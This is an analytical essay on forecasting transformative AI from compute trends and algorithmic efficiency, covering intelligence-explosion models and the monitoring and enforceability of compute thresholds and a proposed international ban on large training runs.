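Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her compute estimates on biology. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which were extrapolations of how much training a neural network would need if it did about as much computation per second as a brain.

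She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, and that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. Her median date was around 2050.

A simplified version of her calculation shows how much the last assumption matters. Take 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly the middle of her distribution, as the requirement with 2020 methods. On her assumptions, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so the requirement is 28 doublings away. Bigger budgets and cheaper chips together supply 0.9 doublings a year. If algorithms halve the requirement every h years, starting in 2020, the gap closes x years after 2025, where

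0.9x + (x + 5)/h = 28

| Halving time for algorithms | Fall in required compute per year | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Cotra's range) | 1.3-fold | 2045 |
| 16 months (image recognition) | 1.7-fold | 2040 |
| 8 months (language models, 2012 to 2023) | 2.8-fold | 2034 |
| 3.6 months | tenfold | 2028 |

This leaves out the ceilings Cotra put on spending and on the total gain from algorithms, which is one reason it gives an earlier date than hers. Replacing her halving time with the 8-month estimate brings the date forward by 11 years. That agrees with a criticism by the blogger Scott Alexander, reported by Epoch AI, that her median may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. Her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

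Cotra chose a slow rate because researchers improve fastest at the tasks they measure, and nobody could measure progress towards transformative AI directly. The tenfold rate in the last row of the table is Ho's best guess for catch-up progress, which may include gains from distillation. Nobody can distil a transformative model before someone has trained one, so using this rate could also make the forecast date too early.

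Faster algorithmic progress also makes the compute requirement matter less. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. At her rate of progress, that is a difference of about 43 years, but it falls to about 24 years if algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 8 months.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought this whole approach was mistaken. In an imagined dialogue published in 2021, he discussed Moravec's 1988 estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, which Moravec had based on his estimate for the retina. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

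According to Yudkowsky, a forecast like Moravec's depends on three things. The first is how much computing power will be available, which a forecaster can extrapolate. The second is how fast people will learn about building minds, which is much harder to predict. The third is how much computing power it takes to build a mind at each level of knowledge, which we know almost nothing about. A good estimate of available computing power can't make up for ignorance of the other two.

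He also denied that we can learn much about the function from biology. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought a skilled builder could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain uses, partly because chips can do long chains of steps that neurons can't. A machine might therefore need little computation for some tasks that take a brain a great deal.

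Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was still useful for putting rough bounds on the date. If companies could afford as much computation as evolution used, they could probably find some way to produce intelligence even without understanding it well. This is a reason to expect transformative AI before then, but it isn't evidence against a much earlier arrival, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

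So far, events fit his objection to the lowest anchor. GPT-4's training run used roughly 20 times the compute Cotra estimated for a human lifetime, and the model was clearly not transformative in her sense. Either 2023 methods needed far more compute than a brain does, or they lacked something that more compute wouldn't supply, and we can't determine which from the total number of operations.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from better methods depends on the size of the training run, which also complicates forecasts in 2020-equivalent compute. If they are right, nobody can say how much compute 2020 methods would have needed at 10³⁵ FLOP without extrapolating far beyond any experiment.

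### A new method on little hardware

Byrnes uses the brain to predict a very different future from the one Cotra forecast. In 2025 he argued that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning method that language models don't have. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the genome that specifies the whole brain is small. Humans also evolved quickly by evolutionary standards from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design were later able to do physics and build rockets.

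Byrnes expects a system using such a method to reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. The largest of those took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. One gaming card running at peak speed would take about a year, and 26 cards would take two weeks. Byrnes thinks developers would parallelise the training early on because they wouldn't want to wait a year for a result.

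He also guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take zero to 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. AI 2027, a widely read forecast based on language models, estimated millions of person-years of research for the same step.

This difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate what people have written, and Byrnes thinks they will struggle to get far beyond that writing. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything that language models can't. Once it reached human level, more training and a little more research would take it further. The jump he forecasts therefore doesn't require AI to improve itself, though he thinks self-improvement could shorten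 it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that researchers would begin with a weaker version of the new method, not the most efficient form of the brain's algorithm. They might combine this early version with language models, adding its benefits to the existing trend in AI progress and perhaps accelerating it. The early version would also probably need an enormous amount of compute. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

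The length of that interval depends on how fast the required compute falls. Suppose the first working version needs a thousand times more compute than the mature one. Closing that gap would take about 13 years at the 16-month halving time for image recognition, a little over six years if the required compute fell threefold a year, and three years if it fell tenfold a year. Byrnes's scenario works only if the early version already needs little compute, or if efficiency improves much faster than any of these rates.

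Byrnes argues that for the transition to be gradual, something must let the new method do impressive work yet keep it short of superintelligence during hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be. Greenblatt answers that the range of human ability may be wide, so that crossing it takes a lot of improvement. Chess programs entered human tournaments in the 1960s and took about 30 years to beat the world champion. But slow hardware held them back for much of that time, while AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator to practise in, went from random moves to superhuman play within hours.

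The history of neural networks partly supports each side. AlexNet's sudden win on two gaming cards shows that a new approach can succeed on cheap hardware. But AlexNet was an inefficient version of a 30-year-old design, and later networks matched it with far less compute. The first transformers also took little compute to train, but transformers became generally useful only after several years and far larger training runs.

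Some of Byrnes's readers also objected that if a much better approach existed, someone would have found it. Newer designs such as Mamba roughly match transformers without clearly beating them, which these readers took as a sign that all of them face a common limit. Another reader replied that the limit might come from the general approach these designs share. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, but he thinks the brain shows that at least one important idea remains undiscovered.

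### Returns to research effort

Algorithmic progress could also speed up without a new paradigm. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, better software lets a company run more of these systems, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and they can improve the software again. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if each round of improvement comes faster than the last.

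Future efficiency gains depend on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that researchers can make each discovery only once. Language-model developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and data, so they can't get those gains again.

The usual measure is r, the returns to research effort. If doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, then r is 1 when efficiency doubles and 2 when it quadruples. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that the speed of research is proportional to software efficiency. To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But research is twice as fast after each doubling, so

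time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into less than three and a half years. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, but progress could become extremely fast before it does.

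To estimate r from the past, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. When progress is steady, r is the ratio of their logarithms:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

If efficiency and effort both triple each year, r is 1. If efficiency grows sixfold while effort triples, r is 1.6, and if it grows tenfold, r is 2.1. Faster measured progress therefore makes an explosion look more likely. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says that replacing the older threefold estimate with his tenfold one should raise r several-fold, but by this formula r only about doubles. The doubling still matters because published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

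### What happens if training compute stops growing

In the formula, all past software progress comes from research effort. But training compute also grew during those years, and some improvements save more compute in larger runs. In a software intelligence explosion, compute by definition grows little, so those extra savings would mostly disappear.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, near the top of the trend since 2010, and software efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute, their product, grows fifteenfold. If training compute then stops growing, because of shortages of power and money or a legal limit, the remaining growth in effective compute depends on how much of the software progress needed larger training runs. In the last row, two thirds of software progress is lost on a logarithmic scale, so effective compute grows 3^(1/3), or 1.44-fold, a year.

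| | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years | Time to grow fifteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing | 15-fold | 3,375-fold | 1 year |
| Compute frozen, all software gains continue | 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.5 years |
| Compute frozen, two thirds of software gains depended on scale | 1.44-fold | 3-fold | 7.4 years |

The same loss would cut r to a third of its value. If r had been 1, each doubling would then take four times as long as the last, even with AI doing all the research.

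The two-thirds share is only an illustration. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as compute to the power of about 0.28. With compute growing fivefold a year, the transformer alone would raise measured software efficiency 1.57-fold a year (5^0.28), even if researchers discovered nothing new. Removing that contribution from a threefold yearly gain would leave a 1.9-fold gain. But a company that already uses transformers may lose much less, because the old and new transformers in their study scaled almost equally well.

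Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a middle case in which algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute were held constant. This would halve r, which could very plausibly block an explosion. Combining this correction with Ho's tenfold rate puts r back at about 1, but neither correction is well measured.

Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question. He suspects that large gains at constant compute are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. He still puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15 percent.

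Gains from better training data may not depend on larger runs, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data has contributed a lot. Better exercises and practice environments might therefore drive an explosion. Forethought sees a difficulty here too, because developers have improved their data largely by drawing on human experts and human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples itself, which takes more computation, and learn new techniques that no human has written about. Forethought assumes that both problems slow every round of improvement by about the same factor, so progress could still accelerate. It would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. However, its essay includes no measurement of either slowdown, and the argument fails if they grow from round to round.

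### Other ways the loop can stall

Research also takes compute for experiments, so adding AI researchers doesn't help much if they are all waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models this with σ, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace experimental compute. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. An intelligence explosion would then require each discovery to make further ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have produced the explosion by themselves.

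Existing data don't settle the value of σ. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. That condition is also at issue in the dispute between Josephson and Davidson over small experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can run more and more experiments on a fixed number of chips as software improves.

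People can also be a bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the outcome of the loop depends on the smaller of two returns: how fast better software increases the amount of AI labour, and how fast AI takes over the research tasks that still need humans. A company with a million copies of an AI that can't choose good experiments may have to wait for the few people who can choose them.

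AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up and then stalls because AI can't improve the remaining part. Code that keeps chips busy is an obvious candidate for such a spurt, since it can't exceed the chip's peak speed.

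### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from more efficient software)

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without more chips or people. They put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate from the effect of extra training compute that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points.

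With r at 1, the next tripling of software efficiency takes three times as much research effort. Seven points of extra capability would have to supply that increase, so each point would need to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points make research a little under twice as productive, short of the threefold increase the loop needs. The product of the three numbers is about 0.6. They add that the gain per point has been rising and that they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

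The threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year and the other inputs stayed the same, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. If half of that progress depended on growing compute, the threshold would return to about 15 percent. The available evidence can't rule out either case. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that scale-dependent gains would also undermine their third number, because they assume that better software raises capability exactly as extra compute does.

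The 9 percent figure is also uncertain. In one METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made its own staff roughly four times as productive. These are self-reports, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't necessarily make discoveries four times as fast. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would mean r was lower. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

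In a July note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly argues that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close.

The NanoGPT speedrun tests more directly whether AI can find efficiency gains. METR gave six AI models the record program from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000 to make it faster. It estimates that human contestants' work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The Decoder reports that AI agents had so far made only small contributions to the speedrun. Recursive's automated system later beat the contestants' best time by about 3 percent, which METR estimates is equivalent to a little over a week of human work. This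 result shows that AI can improve a heavily optimized recipe, but the speedrun has a clear score and each attempt takes little more than a minute. Choosing a new design for a run that takes months is much harder to automate.

### How forecasters now treat efficiency

Cotra assumed a fixed rate of algorithmic progress, but some newer forecasts calculate the rate. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a model in which software efficiency depends on research effort. That effort combines coding by people and AI, compute for experiments, and skill in choosing which experiments to run. As AI gets better at coding and choosing experiments, software improves faster, so the forecast date depends on the strength of this feedback as well as on past trends.

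Modelling the loop removes one arbitrary assumption but adds several others that are no easier to measure. A forecaster can at least compare a fixed halving time with the record, whereas modelling the loop requires estimating how much better AI researchers will get with each improvement in software. METR considers the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship of all.

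Greenblatt told Patel that he expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that outperforms all humans on the job is around 2033, but if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect this to follow, probably within a year. In his reply to Byrnes, he describes this rapid change as beginning on large clusters, not on a gaming card.

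## Limits on training compute and whether they could be monitored

If training keeps getting more efficient, any fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models each year. Some governments already use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, and some researchers want a treaty that would ban the largest training runs. How long either measure would work depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

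### Why governments look at compute

AI developers need algorithms, data and chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, and nobody can tell how many copies exist. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, so inspectors can count them.

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print those processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory the chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that governments could monitor production fairly easily, although China is building its own supply chain. Finding chips already in use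 is harder. They think a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

Compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton observed that breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods that can use a lot of computation than from researchers building their own knowledge into programs. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Regulators can therefore apply a compute limit before a dangerous model exists.

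### Thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, as signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and mainly requires their developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law stops a company from training a model with more compute than these thresholds. Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both.

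A fixed threshold covers more models as budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Regulators might want to raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable, but better methods also make the models below it more capable, which is a reason to lower it.

### A proposed ban on large runs

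Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter system. They believe AI far better than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. They want to postpone building such AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions made under it.

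The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure. Existing models could get at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to let inspectors see its code and training data and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

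By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level they consider dangerous with current methods, partly to leave room for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, so the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

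The agreement would also require any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 unsupervised H100s would take 7.3 days to do 10²² FLOP, the point at which a training run requires approval, and two years to do 10²⁴, the point at which it is banned. Owners of larger clusters could keep them and continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to sign such an agreement.

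### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to make sure that nobody is using them for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to do this. A data centre records what its chips have done, and inspectors check the record, for example by rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

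At the pace assumed earlier for Grok 4, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 90 percent of those hours to rule out such a run within the month. If better algorithms forced governments to lower the limit to 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99 percent of the hours and also visit smaller sites.

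Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they had enough political will. Inspectors on site can often make up for missing technology. But most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed, including chips that securely report their own location, need years of development. They list better algorithms and training spread over many sites among the main difficulties. A limit on the size of each cluster achieves less when developers can easily divide a training run among distant sites.

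### How efficiency erodes a fixed limit

One H100 would need about 40,000 years to do the Grok 4 training run. For one chip to train an equally capable model in a year, the compute needed would have to fall 40,000-fold. If it falls by a constant factor g each year, this takes ln(40,000)/ln(g) years. The same formula gives the time until a run at one of the thresholds could match Grok 4:

| Size of the run | Fall in compute needed | At threefold a year | At tenfold a year | At sixtyfold a year |
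|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | 50-fold | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| MIRI's proposed ban, 10²⁴ FLOP | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| One H100 for a year | 40,000-fold | 9.6 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

The three rates come from past measurements, and nobody knows whether any of them would hold through a further 40,000-fold fall, so these times are not predictions. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, not 60-fold, and the faster rates probably include gains from distillation.

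A very small run may also be unable to match Grok 4, whatever the method. One H100 does about 10²² FLOP in a year, and by Hoffmann's results a run of that size suits a model of at most about 10 billion parameters, which may be too small to store a frontier model's knowledge. But chips will get faster, and a new approach could suddenly cut the compute needed. Matching Grok 4 is also different from becoming dangerous, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

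Even so, the direction of the trend worries supporters of compute limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett is one of Scher's co-authors on the proposed agreement and cites the same range of rates, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. As methods improve, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and start monitoring smaller clusters. He thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

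Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a published method, whereas a government that refuses to admit inspectors can change its mind. He also thinks governments may not realise they have waited too long until it is too late. He therefore wants them to start tracking chips now, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and pay for better monitoring technology, even if they don't yet want to impose limits. He expects the costs to be fairly small. But he also suggests steering small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres, which would make universities and small companies more dependent on the data centres' owners.

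### Who gets a new capability first

Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training a network to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can stay ahead.

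Suppose a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and the requirement falls tenfold each year. A developer that can use 10²⁶ FLOP reaches it after one year, one that can use 10²⁴ after three, and one that can use 10²² after five. By then, the largest developer's 10²⁶ FLOP achieves as much as 10³¹ FLOP would with today's methods. The capability has spread widely, but the largest developer has had four years since reaching it to discover new ones.

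Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing the developers with the most compute. Governments can also use the years before others catch up to prepare. A leading company could use its better models to find and repair security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This approach works less well where attack is easier than defence, as it may be in biology. It also fails where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a large budget now gives almost no advantage at that task.

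Unlike the oversight they recommend, a cap would take away the largest developers' main way of staying ahead. At $3 an hour for an H100, roughly the rate for nanochat's run, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million, which many companies can afford. When better methods brought a new capability within the cap, all of those companies could try to train a model with it, and none could use a much larger run to build defences. The MIRI researchers want to keep dangerous capabilities from appearing anywhere, so this wouldn't trouble them if the cap worked. But it means the cap has to fall at least as fast as methods improve.

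### Whether a cap would also slow algorithms

The times in the table assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. They might not, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain from better methods since the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Forethought argues that if future gains are mostly of this kind, a cap would also slow progress in algorithms, giving governments less reason to restrict research.

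According to the figures Forethought uses, efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed the same size. At the slower rate, it would be nearly 10 years before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4, compared with about 5 at the faster rate. Progress might be slower still, because most of the gain at constant compute came from the switch to transformers, which developers have already made.

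The same reasoning counts against letting compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. A proposal called AI 2040 would do this, letting the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make the best methods harder to miss. If researchers had first built a transformer in 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by so much that they would have noticed.

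This evidence comes almost entirely from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody has measured how gains from later stages depend on scale. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, works poorly in small models because they succeed too rarely. But some improvements may help small runs more. Forethought cites a study finding that filtering the training text helps less as compute grows. Patel and Han measured their large gains from better text in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, far below any proposed cap.

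Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute researchers need to discover better methods. He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments took in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware to test. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

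About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is roughly 500 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-2's training compute and applies to each run separately, so it would have stopped even fewer innovations.

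These figures exclude failed experiments and later tests in larger models, so they may understate how much caps would slow research. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 (excluding those that need almost no computation) will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps near that level could begin to slow research.

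Barnett's study is compatible with Forethought's argument, because he counts innovations without weighing how much each one helped. Researchers discovered the transformer with little compute, but developers got most of its benefit from much larger runs. A cap would therefore do more to limit what developers gain from some methods than to stop researchers from finding them. It would also give researchers a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as Barnett notes, and those methods would weaken the cap the most.

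### Whether training compute measures risk

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, objects to fixed thresholds in general. In a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports her point. Pilz and colleagues say it took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's agreement would require approval, but warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose also typically takes less than 1 percent of its original training compute.

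Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that thresholds aren't enough but defend them as one tool among many, a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. They would keep the filter and add tests of what models can do. Hooker's criticism is more damaging to a ban than to a filter, because a ban meant to keep anyone from ever building a superintelligence fails if it misses one, whereas regulators using a filter can miss some risky models and still learn a lot about the ones they examine.

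Heim and Koessler also think regulators could use effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computation. In principle this would stop the erosion, but regulators would have to know how fast methods are improving. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ if methods improved threefold a year, or to 10²² if they improved tenfold a year. Regulators don't have enough evidence to choose between these rates.

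Developers are also using more compute after the initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. With enough extra computation, a model below a threshold might do as well as one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that changing the threshold wouldn't easily solve this, because total compute would depend on how each customer runs the model, so regulators couldn't assign one number to the model itself.

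Giving 100,000 times more computation at this stage to a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of it, because developers need to do a lot of research to make such large amounts useful. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses did take that much computation, only large clusters could provide it, and regulators might already be monitoring those.

He is more worried about what happens once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. The MIRI agreement therefore focuses on stopping training. It would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think those models could do much to help create a superintelligence.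 That judgement is less certain now that AI systems have begun to find better training methods, as one did in the NanoGPT speedrun.

### Restricting research

Since a cap leaves researchers free to improve algorithms, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. The agreement would cover research into better AI chips and into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the rest. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

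Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They see no alternative because, without restrictions, they expect required compute to keep falling threefold each year, and because a single discovery can equal about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about approaches that need far less compute. A system like the one Byrnes expects, trained with about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, wouldn't need approval under their thresholds.

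They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Barnett admits that this could fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if governments wouldn't open their secret programmes to inspection. These checks would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. The estimate may also be too low, since students and volunteers have improved training methods in the NanoGPT speedrun.

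The closest precedent in the United States is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovers it, and it remains unresolved whether this is constitutional. Methods for training AI would be harder to separate from ordinary science. An update rule such as Muon can train both medical models and chatbots, so its inventors wouldn't know whether an exemption for medical research allowed them to publish it. The restrictions would also cover much of the work that makes AI cheaper and lets universities with few chips contribute to the field.

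The agreement would give governments new powers to track chips, inspect training runs and question researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse them. They propose to limit the danger by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the process transparent. They also argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up controlling it. This argument will persuade people who think superintelligence may come soon, but it gives those who think it is far off little reason to accept the new powers.

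Scher and colleagues also argue that leaving research alone could eventually lead to more surveillance. If the compute needed to train dangerous models keeps falling, home computers will at some point be able to train them, and governments that wanted to prevent this would have to monitor everyone who owns one. They doubt such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.
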